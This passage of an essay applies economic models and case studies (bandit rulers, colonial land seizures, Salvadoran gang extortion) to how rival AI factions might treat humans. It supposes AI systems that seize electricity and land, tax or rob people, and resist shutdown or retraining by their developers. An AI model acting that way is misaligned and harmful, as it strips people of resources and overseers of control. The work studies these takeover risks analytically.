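The family gets a house only because neither faction has a use for a second one. But suppose A can use 60% of the territory's electricity, B can use 50%, and people need 20%. A takes 60%, B takes the remaining 40%, and people get nothing. This too is efficient, because any electricity for people would have to come from a faction that wants it. If A could use only 30% and B only 40%, people would get everything they need.

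People's share therefore depends on whether the factions ever have enough. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without limits on consumption, "the strongest agent gets all the resources". They defend the limits by pointing out that people can physically consume only so much, and that the desire for endless wealth is a desire for things like status and influence. That defense is reasonable for a model of people, but it doesn't apply to a faction that wants as many computers as possible, and Mohseni assumes that factions have insatiable goals of this kind.

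The model also leaves out several things that might protect the weak. In it, the strong lose nothing by taking, nobody forms alliances, and everybody agrees on who is stronger. Two evenly matched factions might not know which of them would win, and could end up in a damaging fight, as they might over a dam.

In one of Richter and Rubinstein's extensions, strength can differ from house to house. Suppose the family could hold the hill house against anyone, perhaps because it knows the ground or could burn the house down before leaving. B would then have to stay in the marsh, and the jungle would produce the same result as the market. People caught between factions could therefore benefit more from being able to defend or destroy a few important things than from having a legal claim to many.

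It may also matter how many victims a strong agent can rob at once. In *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017) find that under slightly weaker assumptions, the strongest agents don't always get their first choice. They attribute this to the rule that a stronger agent robs only one weaker agent at a time. If A needs both B's steel and people's copper to build anything, taking only the copper may not be worthwhile.

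### The argument from a common law

Rival AI systems might have reasons of their own to respect human property. The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, asks why people today don't rob or kill retirees, who could hardly resist everyone else. Hanson's answer relies on law and fear of precedent more than on kindness. Applied to AI factions, the argument has roughly five steps:

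1. The factions need a law to keep the peace among themselves, since fighting is expensive.
2. Breaking that law to rob a group takes costly coordination, so the group must own enough to repay the effort.
3. The first robbery makes later ones easier to organize, so each robber has more reason to fear becoming a victim.
4. If people are well integrated into the factions' society, they will hear about the plan early, retaliate against its proposers or suggest other victims. Robbing them will also disrupt their dealings with everyone else.
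5. The factions therefore expect to lose more than they gain, and leave people's property alone.

The third step is the most interesting because it could protect people who have no strength of their own. Suppose ten equally strong factions each own property worth 10, people own another 10, and every robbery destroys half of what the robbers take. If the factions rob people together, each gains 0.5. If they then turn on one of their own members, chosen at random, they destroy about 5 more, which costs each faction an average of 0.5. Robbing people is a mistake if the factions expect more than one attack on a member to follow.

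This protection needs several factions. If there are only two and they rob people together, neither can then gather a coalition against the other. They may still attack each other, but they could have done that without robbing anyone.

Hanson's two conditions are that the machines remain integrated into human society and that they grow more powerful gradually and peacefully, respecting the law at each step. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he suggests making the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent and using the same institutions to keep the peace within each group and between the two. He also calls for strong legal enforcement of retirement contracts, so that older generations could live on their savings after their work had lost its value.

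### Where the factions could draw the line

The fear of precedent disappears if everyone is confident that the robberies will stop with people. In the example with ten factions, each would then keep its gain of 0.5 and lose nothing later. The factions would need a rule that protected all of them but not people.

One candidate is a rule that protects anyone able to retaliate. It largely enforces itself, because the threat of retaliation already discourages attacks. But any faction that expects to weaken should worry that one bad year could end its protection. A rule that protects all AI systems, however weak, doesn't have this problem. Workers have a reason to protect retirees because they expect to grow old, but no AI faction expects to become human, so people would be less safe under this second rule than the retirees in Hanson's comparison.

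The factions could also get the law they need without sharing a legal system with people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein describes how AI systems might pool money for police forces that protect them from rogue humans and rogue AIs. Goldstein also argues that humans and AIs may struggle to agree on limits to a war, because such limits usually rely on things both sides have. Two countries can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory.

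Colonial powers often recognized one another's claims to land while ignoring those of weaker peoples. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal agreed to divide newly discovered lands between them without consulting the people who lived there. In 1803, the United States paid France $15 million for Louisiana, although Native nations still held most of it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the powers agreed to notify one another when they claimed new stretches of African coast, but no sub-Saharan government had a delegate. The powers' respect for one another's claims was imperfect, since they also fought each other at times, but it could last for long periods.

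Hanson could fairly reply that these peoples lived apart from the powers that robbed them. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* observes that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture.

The Cherokee are a harder case for this reply. By the late 1820s, they had a written constitution and a newspaper, and many farmed and traded much as their white neighbors did. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery anyway, and the federal government didn't stop it. In 1838, the army forced out most of the remaining Cherokee, and thousands of people died. The white settlers who received the land had little reason to fear losing it the same way, because everyone could see that the land was being taken from the Cherokee and not from white people.

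A few cases can't show how often integration fails to protect people, and the Cherokee were still a separate nation with their own territory. But fear of setting a precedent seems weak when the robbers and the victims are easy to tell apart, and few groups would be easier to tell apart than humans and AI systems.

### Contracts between people and AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) proposes a way to give AI systems a stake in human law. The article starts from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. If a capable system turns out to have the wrong goals, the company has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the system has strong reason to resist because either would stop it from achieving its goals. Each side therefore does best by attacking first, even though both would prefer peace.

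Some illustrative figures show how trade could change this.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 50 each | 110 each |
| Only one attacks | 80 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 80 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Both attack | 20 each | 20 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because it gets 80 instead of 50 if the other holds back and 20 instead of 0 if the other attacks. With trade, a side that expects peace would get 30 less by attacking than by holding back. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace requires each side to believe that the other will hold back. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help by giving both sides the same expectations.

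A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because the destroyed side couldn't sue. A simple right not to be shut down wouldn't work either, because humans couldn't credibly promise to honor it as AI systems grew stronger. Salib and Goldstein instead recommend letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. People might then trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for an ordinary court to enforce, and the prospect of many more deals would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

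Ownership would also give AI systems something to lose. A system that expects its developer to shut it down has little to fear from further punishment, but one with property and contracts might obey the law to avoid a fine.

Governments sometimes protect the property of groups without political power. As Salib and Goldstein point out, American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote. Governments could tax these groups until their rights were almost worthless, but few do, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. This suggests that trade encourages peace, but it is weaker evidence that people with nothing left to trade would be safe.

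The article's model treats all AI systems as one player, so it doesn't cover rivalry between factions. It also applies only to AI systems of moderate power, a wide category that includes some systems more capable than humans. Salib and Goldstein exclude "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

Trade could fail before AI systems became that powerful. Salib and Goldstein accept Smith's exception to comparative advantage, in which an AI system short of energy rather than chips would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. The two factions in the territory both want its electricity, so the people there are close to this exception.

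### Who enforces the law?

Salib and Goldstein consider the objection that law might not matter much. Some scholars of international relations argue that states obey international law only when it suits them, because no higher authority enforces it. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, their users and the police are already subject to domestic law. That is a good answer for AI systems that these people can still control, but two AI factions that no government can defeat are in much the same position as rival states.

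Mohseni makes a similar objection to both proposals. Contract and property rights support trade only while continued trade is worth more to an AI system than breaking the rules. The gains from trading with people shrink as the system's independence, θ, approaches 1.

A court can add to people's leverage by threatening to penalize an AI. Like sabotage, a penalty that reduces the AI's output by a fraction γ of its full output raises the most it will concede from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. Suppose people need 25% of resources and θ is 0.9. A penalty that cuts the AI's output by 20% is enough, because the AI will then concede up to 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and the penalty stays the same size, γ falls to 0.02 and the AI will concede at most 12%. To maintain people's leverage, courts would have to be able to impose penalties that grow about as fast as the AI's output.

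Some laws might still bind an AI system after people had lost all such leverage. Mohseni argues that the enforcer must then be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint built into the system itself, which is a form of alignment.

Rivalry between AI systems might partly enforce human property rights. Faction A could defend a human-run power plant against faction B simply because B would grow stronger by taking it. This would protect the operators from B for as long as A found it useful, but it wouldn't protect them from A.

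An enforcer stronger than both factions would solve that problem, but it could also seize property itself. Suppose a guard arrives in the three-house jungle who can keep A and B out of the hill house. The guard could let the family move back in or take the house. Its choice depends on what it wants and, if it expects to stay for years, on whether it can collect more from the family by letting them live there.

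## Competition among rulers who can take by force

A guard who lets a family stay in its home but collects part of its harvest is still taking by force. The family is prey, meaning it produces something a stronger party wants and can seize. How badly prey fare depends on how much the stronger party takes. A shopkeeper can stay in business after handing a gang a tenth of each week's sales, but probably not after losing the whole stock.

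Rivalry could lead an AI faction to take less from people for fear that they will leave for its rival, or to take more to fund a fight over who controls them. Economists have modeled both possibilities.

### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory and used his army to suppress bandits. Most of those people apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he took from them every year instead of robbing them once and leaving. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains why. A roving bandit takes everything, since the next bandit would take whatever was left, and people stop producing things to steal. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can come back next year, so he leaves people enough to keep working.

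A stationary bandit also gains from protecting his subjects, because dead or ruined people pay no taxes. Olson calls this stake in the territory's output an "encompassing interest" and compares the bandit to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle. But a rancher may also get rid of the herd when the land becomes more valuable for something else.

Even a secure ruler takes as much as he can. Suppose people produce 100 without taxes and one less for each percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most at a rate of 50%, when people produce 50 and keep 25. He will also neglect some projects that would benefit the territory. He won't build a flood wall that costs 10 and adds 15 to output, because he would collect only 7.5 of that 15.

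Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of this argument treats the ruler as roughly a profit-maximizer, which Stalin and Mao were not. An AI faction might pursue revenue more consistently than a dictator does, but it would do so to serve its own goal, and would protect people only while they were a good source of revenue.

### Punishing an AI or fleeing from it

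Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies Olson's reasoning to an AI that does not value human welfare. The AI wants zinc that humans own, and it can either buy or steal it. Thompson begins with humans in a strong position and then weakens that position case by case.

In the first case, a government can punish the AI. Suppose stealing the zinc is worth 100 to the AI, buying it is worth 5 after paying for it, and a punished theft leaves the AI 50 worse off overall. If humans lose 60 by letting a theft pass and 20 by punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. But if they lose only 10 by letting it pass, they won't punish it, and the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. A faction could exploit that tolerance by stealing small amounts.

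In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighboring areas. Humans can respond to a theft by permanently moving some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI now has a third option, which Thompson calls skimming. It takes some of the zinc but leaves enough that people stay.

Let S be what the AI gains in a month by stealing everything, T what it gains by skimming, and s what it can still get each month after people have fled. As in the cartel calculations, δ is its patience, the value today of one unit of gain next month. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S now plus δs/(1 − δ) later. Skimming is at least as good when

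T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is the extra gain from stealing this month. The left side is next month's loss from having driven people away, discounted to today. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims when 90δ is at least 60, which requires a patience δ of at least about 0.67. At a patience of 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110. At 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and stealing is worth 190.

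### Trapped people and payment in advance

In Thompson's third case, people cannot escape, perhaps because one AI dominates the others or because the AIs collude. People who lose everything can still hurt the AI, since they have less reason to produce zinc afterwards. The AI therefore compares taking 40 every month with taking 100 once and much less from then on. Thompson calls the moderate option taxation here, but the condition is again δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

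Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Developers could undermine that patience if they try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals. A powerful AI that cares only about this month would have no reason to leave people anything for the next one. By the same reasoning, a patient slave owner would provide food, health care and education if they raised output enough, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. This is a very low standard of protection, and it gives nothing to people too old or ill to produce.

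In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it can't gain from restraint. If people produce a large surplus, it takes all of it. They therefore produce only enough to live on, and the AI must pay in advance if it wants more. Suppose buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI, spending its effort elsewhere is worth 30, and robbing people who have almost nothing is worth 10. The AI pays if it values a gain at the time of delivery at 60% or more of the same gain now, because 0.6 × 50 = 30. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone at subsistence.

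This case draws on Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. Its strength is that nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet. But it depends on a change in the payoffs. When people were fleeing or trapped, Thompson assumed that buying zinc was worth less to the AI than robbing people who produced very little. Here, Thompson assumes that buying is worth more. Under the earlier assumption, the AI would never pay in advance. The model also leaves out the possibility that an AI this strong could seize its payment back.

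### How much of the benefit comes from rivalry?

Thompson concludes that competition creates a "market for theft" in which AIs attract people by taking less from them. The model only partly supports this. The same condition applies to the AI with or without rivals, and when the AI is patient, people lose the same amount each month either way. The model has only one level of skimming, so it can't show a rival pushing the take down from 40 to 30.

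Thompson assumes that people who flee a thief lose less than people who stay. A footnote suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc, is more benevolent or is better at stealing. An identical rival might also skim if it were patient, but an impatient one would rob the newcomers too.

Rivalry can still help people in this model. An impatient AI takes everything from trapped people every month, but it can do so only once to people who can then reach a gentler rival. Flight may also leave the AI with less than it could get from demoralized people who had to stay. The AI would need a patience of 0.8 to restrain itself if trapped people would still yield 25 a month, but only 0.67 if flight cut its later takings to 10.

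Thompson leaves out a step needed for a stronger result. If families can move freely, the factions undercut each other as Bertrand's sellers do, until what they take barely covers the cost of hosting a family, say 5 a month. If moving costs a family the equivalent of 15 a month, A can take up to 15 more than B before anyone leaves. Competition limits what the factions take only if people can move and know what B will take when they arrive.

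### When human output isn't worth having

All four cases assume that the AI wants what people produce. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, which shows that people may still have useful work to do, but not that the work is worth the land and energy they use.

If the AI can clear the land and run its own mines there after taking everything, the figure s in the condition includes the output of those mines.

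| What the AI gets each month after taking everything (s) | Patience it needs to choose restraint |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | No amount is enough |

Once machines earn as much from the land as the AI could collect from the people living on it, the AI's patience no longer protects those people. Thompson rules this out by assuming that T is always larger than s. If an AI needs nothing from people, Thompson suggests that they could pay it to limit the harm it does them, but bystanders would struggle to raise the money or enforce the deal.

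### Rulers who might lose their territory

Rivalry can also make a patient faction act like an impatient one. Suppose A has a patience of 0.9 but a 30% chance each month of losing its territory to B. It values a gain from that territory next month at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of the same gain now. That is below 0.67, so A takes everything immediately. Olson makes the same point about kings, whose subjects had a selfish reason to wish them a long life.

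*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Until 2009, an armed group called the FDLR controlled most villages in the chiefdom of Basile. It taxed the villages, settled disputes and rarely attacked. Kindness is an unlikely explanation, because some of the group's founders had taken part in the 1994 Rwandan genocide and it had weak ties to the local population. In the two years before 2009, poll taxes brought in about $500 a year per village, six times as much as pillaging.

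Then 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers drove the group into a nearby forest. It could no longer tax the villages, but it could still raid them. Its pillaging there rose by 350%, but didn't change in other villages in the study. A former member of an armed group told the researchers that before losing a village, "we make sure to steal as much as possible".

Only about 18 of the 239 villages were in the territory that the group lost, but Henn and colleagues checked other explanations, including retaliation and fighting with the army, and found that they didn't account for the result. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, the journal version of the study, reports that pillaging didn't rise when the state negotiated with rebels instead, although negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. People caught between AI factions might similarly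 suffer most from a faction that has lost control of them but can still reach them.

### Lords who fight over peasants

Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, reach a much darker conclusion about competition. Their model starts with peasants and bandits. Each peasant divides a day between farming and guarding the harvest. In the simplest version, a peasant who spends a share x of the day on guarding keeps a share x of the harvest, and so ends up with

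x(1 − x)

The peasant keeps the most when x is ½. He then grows half of what a full day's farming would produce and keeps half of that, or 0.25 of a full day's output. If bandits earned more than peasants, some peasants would become bandits, and if they earned less, some bandits would become peasants, so both earn 0.25. Among 1,000 people there are 500 peasants and 500 bandits, and they produce 250, a quarter of what 1,000 full-time farmers could.

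A lord can improve on this by hiring guards, who protect many peasants at once. But the guards can also collect tribute, so the peasants still spend half their time protecting their harvest, now from the lord. If there are several lords, each also hires warriors to hold territory against the others and to keep the peasants in. *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas 2011) gives these results in an example with 1,000 people, where a lord can easily gain territory by adding warriors.

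| Number of lords | Peasants | Bandits | Guards | Warriors | Total output | Left for the lords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| One | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 150 |
| Two | 571 | 0 | 143 | 286 | 286 | 36 |
| Four | 500 | 0 | 125 | 375 | 250 | 0 |

A single lord raises output from 250 to 400 by ending banditry. If new lords can enter freely, they do so until there are four, and output falls back to 250. The lords spend the gain on warriors, for the same reason that rivals in the dam contest spend much of the prize fighting for it.

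In the table, however, competition does not make ordinary people poorer. Peasants, guards, warriors and bandits all earn 0.25 in every row. The single lord kept the whole gain from order, so competition destroys only the lord's profit. Ordinary people become poorer when lords are better than bandits at taking things. In one of Skaperdas's examples, peasants respond to such a lord by spending two-thirds of their time on protection, and their income falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Konrad and Skaperdas show that if this lord also needs more than a sixth of the population as an elite guard, total output can be lower than with no lord at all.

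The model probably also understates the harm because its lords divide the land according to their strength without burning any of it. Unlike the lords, AI factions would use machines as warriors, which wouldn't take people away from farming but would use electricity and land that people need.

Peasants would do best by governing and protecting themselves if they faced only bandits, but their villages would also have to defend themselves against the lords. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, defense takes half of each villager's time when there are two lords and three-quarters when there are four, leaving the villagers worse off than peasants under a lord.

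### Why nobody believes a promise of lower tribute

A lord could try to attract peasants by promising to take less. Suppose lord A promises to take 20 of every 100 bushels that peasants grow, instead of 50. The peasants stop guarding their barns and plant more, but at harvest time A takes 70, and no judge can stop him. Peasants who expect this ignore the promise and keep guarding their barns.

Skaperdas contrasts the lord with a modern security company, whose clients can sue it if its guards rob them. A lord's guards have the same means to rob people but answer only to the lord. The lord may also lose the territory to a rival before the time comes to keep a promise. Konrad and Skaperdas therefore assume that tribute depends on how much each side could take or keep by force, regardless of any promises. Leeson (2007), in *Anarchy, Monopoly, and Predation*, similarly finds that repeated dealing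 may not sustain cooperation when one party is physically stronger. In his example, a landlord with a local monopoly extorts tenants in violation of contracts they entered voluntarily.

The AI in Thompson's model holds back from stealing because it is patient, so people don't need to believe a promise from it. But Skaperdas gives several reasons to doubt that patience is enough, including that punishments are hard to keep up. People in Thompson's model respond to one theft by leaving forever. If the AI apologized and offered to only skim from then on, they might do better by returning, and an AI that expected them to return would have less reason not to steal.

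Patience can also make rivals more likely to fight. Suppose A and B each spend 30 a month in peacetime on forces to guard against the other. A war would cost each of them an extra 100 this month, but the winner would get both territories and have nobody left to guard against. If each has an even chance of winning, a war saves each an average of 30 a month from next month on. At a patience of 0.7, those savings are worth 70 today, so the factions keep the peace. At 0.9, they are worth 270, so the factions fight. In these examples, a faction with a patience between 0.67 and 0.77 spares the people under it and leaves its rival alone. A more patient faction would still spare the people but would go to war.

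### Whether people can leave

The two models disagree mainly because people can move in one and not in the other. Thompson's humans can take part of their zinc production to a rival. Konrad and Skaperdas's peasants can't leave the land, so a lord gets more of them by conquering territory. Konrad and Skaperdas grant that many governments now compete for mobile people by offering lower taxes and better services. They argue that this was far less common for most of history, from ancient Mesopotamia to feudal Europe, when peasants stayed on the same land as rulers changed.

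Being able to move repeatedly also protects families when rulers can't make believable promises. If B attracts families by taking 20 and then raises its take to 70, they can return to A the next month. B therefore has a reason to keep its take low even though no court can enforce its promises. If moving is so hard that families can do it only once, B can treat them as badly as A did after they arrive.

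But whether people can leave depends partly on their rulers. Suppose 1,000 families live under A, which takes 40 a month from each, and B offers to take 20. Matching the offer would cost A 20,000 a month and closing the border would cost 5,000, so A would rather close the border. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The factions could also agree to send back anyone who fled, much as Southern planters used the law to stop one another from hiring away workers. Rivalry between rulers helps their subjects only if closing the border is expensive or somebody else keeps it open.

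### Leaving by road and by network

People living between AI factions might be able to change factions without leaving home. A translator in faction A's territory could start working for faction B over a network. Switching this way would be quicker and cheaper than moving, but it would protect less of what A could take.

| What a person needs | Moving into B's territory | Working for B from home |
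|---|---|---|
| A way out | A border that A can't close | A connection that A can't cut |
| Something useful to bring | Skills and tools, but not a farm or power plant | Skills and copied files, but not records that only A holds |
| Safety from A afterwards | Yes, unless A's drones can reach that far | No, because A can still seize the person's home and food |
| A welcome from B | Only if B gains more from the person than hosting costs | Only if B wants the work |

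Working for B from home might not stop A from taxing the income. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied how armed groups in eastern Congo taxed mining income. When the price of coltan, a bulky ore, went up, they settled at the mines and taxed it there. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for it rose, they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. A faction that couldn't see what the translator earned from B could likewise tax the translator's rent and electricity.

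Both kinds of exit also require that factions can't raid each other's areas. Thompson assumes this, but two AI factions might be able to reach the same villages with drones or through the same computer networks. If A takes 40 of a village's 100 and leaves 60 for next month, B can take the 60. A then has no reason to hold back, however patient it is, and both factions behave like roving bandits. Native trappers faced a similar problem when a beaver they spared could end up in someone else's trap.

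The threat of leaving also protects only people whose departure would hurt the faction. A faction that wants a family's land but not its work would prefer that the family leave. Even among people whose work it wants, an engineer with portable skills can leave more easily than a farmer whose skills depend on one valley. If A has to take the same amount from everyone, it may take little to avoid losing the engineers, which also benefits the farmers. But if A can tell the two groups apart, it can take 10 from each engineer and 40 from each farmer.

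## What a truce between gangs did to the people they extorted

Models of predatory rulers disagree about whether people are better off when the rulers compete, and extortionists seldom leave records that could settle the question. In El Salvador, however, a delivery company was recording what it paid two gangs when they agreed to a truce after years of fighting. Brown, Montero and colleagues (2025) used those records in *Market Structure and Extortion* to measure what the truce cost the gangs' victims.

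### Two gangs and a pact

In 2015, El Salvador had the world's highest murder rate, 103 per 100,000 people. Much of the killing came from two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, which fought over neighborhoods so they could extort the businesses there. They made little from drugs. *Gangs, Truce and their Effects on Firms* (Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer, 2023) cites an estimate that Salvadoran firms paid about $786 million in extortion in 2014, around 3% of GDP.

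The government negotiated a truce in 2012. Murders fell by more than half within a month, but the government called it off the following year. On March 26, 2016, the gangs unexpectedly announced a pact of their own. Each would stay out of the other's territory and stop attacking its members, and a committee of 12 would settle disputes. One gang representative admitted the pact wasn't perfect: "There's always someone that shoots, but that is why we are here." The gangs did not promise to take less from businesses.

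The delivery company supplied shops and pharmacies all over the country. Before delivering in gang territory, a driver met a gang representative and phoned the company's security team, which confirmed the payment amount with the gang and recorded it. This made it hard for drivers to invent payments. The team recorded 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019. The average payment was about $8, and the total for a truck facing any extortion was about $16 a day, roughly half the cost of a driver's labor.

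Drivers paid where they made deliveries and could usually pass through other gang areas for free. Unlike the bribes at successive checkpoints in Aceh, a gang's charge therefore didn't depend on how many other payments a truck made along its route.

### Contested areas and one-gang areas

Before the pact, the company paid more in places where the gangs competed. Rivalry might have raised extortion, or the gangs might have competed for richer districts because shops there could afford to pay more. Comparing places at one moment can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of wealth.

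Brown and colleagues instead compared how payments changed after the pact in areas where both gangs had been fighting and in areas that one gang already ruled. The one-gang areas had little rivalry for the pact to end, but they went through the same national events, such as inflation. Suppose the average payment rose from $8.00 to $10.00 in contested areas and from $8.00 to $8.40 in one-gang areas. National events could explain the 40 cents, which leaves $1.60, or 20% of the original payment, as the effect of the pact.

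The researchers classified municipalities by each gang's share of the killings there over the previous three years. They squared the shares and added the results. An even split between two gangs gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while a split of 95% and 5% gives about 0.9. They treated the quarter of municipalities with the highest scores as having no competition.

The method works only if payments in contested and uncontested areas would have followed the same trend without the pact. Nobody can observe that, but the trends were similar beforehand. After the pact, gang killings fell in the contested areas and barely changed in the others, so the classification seems to have correctly identified where gangs were rivals. Robbery, theft and domestic violence showed no significant change, so a general improvement in public order is a less likely explanation.

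### Fewer killings, higher payments

The national murder rate fell by nearly half in the three months after the pact and stayed near that level through 2019. In the formerly contested areas, extortion payments rose by about 20% to 25% compared with areas with only one gang. The increase was gradual and became statistically significant after about four months.

The result held up when the researchers changed their methods. When they identified contested areas by prisoners' gang membership, the estimated increase was 24% to 28%. When they compared stretches of the same delivery route, some in contested areas and some not, it was about 23%. The estimates also changed little when they accounted for a police campaign that began around the same time.

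Payments rose by 35% in the more developed municipalities but did not increase significantly in the less developed ones. The gangs charged more each time but didn't collect noticeably more often.

### What the rivalry had restrained

The company's drivers had to pay whichever gang controlled the street where they were delivering. Unlike the patients in the medicine example, they could never get a lower price by turning to a rival seller, so the gangs had not been undercutting each other before the pact.

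Brown and colleagues argue that rivalry had held payments down by keeping the gangs busy. A gang has a limited number of members, and those who are fighting can't watch trucks or threaten drivers. War also makes collecting payments more dangerous.

Their model turns this into a calculation. Suppose shops buy 100 − P crates from a distributor at a price of P. If the gangs charge the distributor e for each crate, it earns the most by selling (100 − e)/2 crates. A gang that controls a share s of the territory and fights with intensity h then earns

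s × e × (100 − e)/2 − 50he

where s = ½ + √h − √h′ and h′ is the rival's intensity. The last term, 50he, is the assumption that matters, because it makes fighting more expensive for a gang that is also trying to collect a lot. (The 50 is an illustrative figure.)

| | Gangs fight | Gangs keep the pact |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of fighting by each gang | 0.086 | 0 |
| Extortion per crate | 41.4 | 50 |
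| Price that shops pay | 70.7 | 75 |
| Crates delivered | 29.3 | 25 |
| Each gang's gain | 429 | 625 |

While the gangs fight, each charges 41.4 per crate, because charging 1 more would bring in about 4.3 and add the same amount to its costs. When they stop fighting, that extra cost disappears, and each raises its charge by 21%, to what a single gang would demand. Shops then pay 6% more than they did during the fighting, whereas without any gangs they would have paid 50.

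Several tests support this explanation. Arrests for gang-related threats rose after the pact, while arrests for other threats did not. Gangs also seem to have raised their charges more for deliveries to shops that bought more, and to have taken longer to collect, perhaps because they bargained harder. Richer customers don't seem to be the reason, since household income and spending didn't change significantly. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody could record how gang members spent their time.

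In a separate study, Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer surveyed small firms before and after the pact and also found that gangs treated victims more harshly. Firms were no more likely to face extortion afterwards, but when gangs demanded money, firms were 6 percentage points less likely to pay. Losses from property damage, which gangs often inflict on those who refuse, rose by 10%. Firms in the places most exposed to the pact cut their staff by about 2%. The study measured exposure by the earlier murder rate. This is a less precise guide to rivalry than the mix of gangs, because a single gang can also kill many people.

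### From the driver to the patient

The delivery company passed the cost on to shops. Its margin, the difference between what it paid for goods and what it charged shops, rose by about 12% on the deliveries closest to where it paid extortion. Each extra dollar of extortion added nearly a dollar to what those shops paid. The company raised its margins most on goods that people can't easily do without, such as staple foods, and made no significant change on toiletries. Poor households, which spend a larger share of their income on food, probably suffered most.

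Drug prices at pharmacies rose by about 8% in the formerly contested areas. Hospital visits for chronic conditions that these drugs treat, such as diabetes, rose by about 9%, while total visits did not change significantly. The increase is little more than one extra visit a month in an average municipality, but it suggests that some people, who may never have met a gang member, had stopped taking medicine they needed.

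The company's recorded extortion payments alone can't explain the 8% rise in drug prices. An average truck carried about $3,500 worth of goods, so a 20% increase on $16 of extortion adds about $3, or less than 0.1% of the value of the load. Other distributors' drugs rose in price by about as much, so their suppliers may have faced larger demands. Pharmacies may also have paid gangs directly, although the health ministry told the researchers that this was much less common. So the evidence that drug prices rose is stronger than the evidence about how extortion raised them.

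### What fewer deaths were worth

Salvadorans paid more in extortion and fewer of them were murdered, so whether the truce was good for them depends on how they weigh the two changes.

The fall in the murder rate cut an average person's risk of being murdered by about 1 in 2,000 a year. A 20% rise in extortion from $786 million would be about $157 million, or $25 for each of the country's roughly 6.3 million people. Someone willing to pay at most $25 for that reduction in risk values each death avoided at $25 × 2,000 = $50,000, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life.

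The pact looks much more expensive if prices rose by more than the extortion did. If everything became 8% more expensive, as drugs did, someone who spent $2,000 a year would lose $160. The pact would then be worth it only to people who valued each death avoided at $320,000 or more.

Brown and colleagues conclude that higher extortion cancels a sizable part, and possibly all, of the benefit of fewer murders. Economists usually value a statistical life at far more than $50,000, so this conclusion makes sense only if the harm to consumers went well beyond the extra payments, or if the pact caused only part of the fall in murders. The calculation also assumes that extortion rose everywhere, but the study found an increase only in formerly contested areas.

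Average effects don't show which residents gained and which lost. A teenager on a street that both gangs claimed might have gained a great deal from the pact, while a diabetic in a safer part of the same town might mainly have paid more for medicine. In one survey of Salvadorans about the government's earlier truce, 47% said it had mainly benefited the gangs, and only 16% said it had benefited the general population.

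### One gang takes over São Paulo

A pact leaves two gangs that could start fighting again, but in São Paulo, Brazil, a single gang, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), became dominant. It began in São Paulo state's prisons and controlled them by the early 2000s. Criminals who expected to end up in prison had good reason to obey it outside, and it used this power to take over the wholesale drug trade. In the city's favelas, or slums, it set up informal courts and banned killings it hadn't approved.

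São Paulo had almost 50 murders per 100,000 people in 1999 and 10 in 2013. Many people credit the PCC, but the decline began before the gang's rise. *Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Mello and colleagues, 2018) tries to isolate the gang's effect by studying 510 favelas that the PCC entered at different times between 2005 and 2009. The paper dates the gang's arrival in each favela from the first call to an anonymous crime hotline that mentioned the PCC.

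Violent crime fell by about 11% after the PCC arrived. Murder fell by an estimated 16%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Property crime didn't change. These results suggest that the gang contributed to the peace but was probably not the main cause of a decline as large as São Paulo's.

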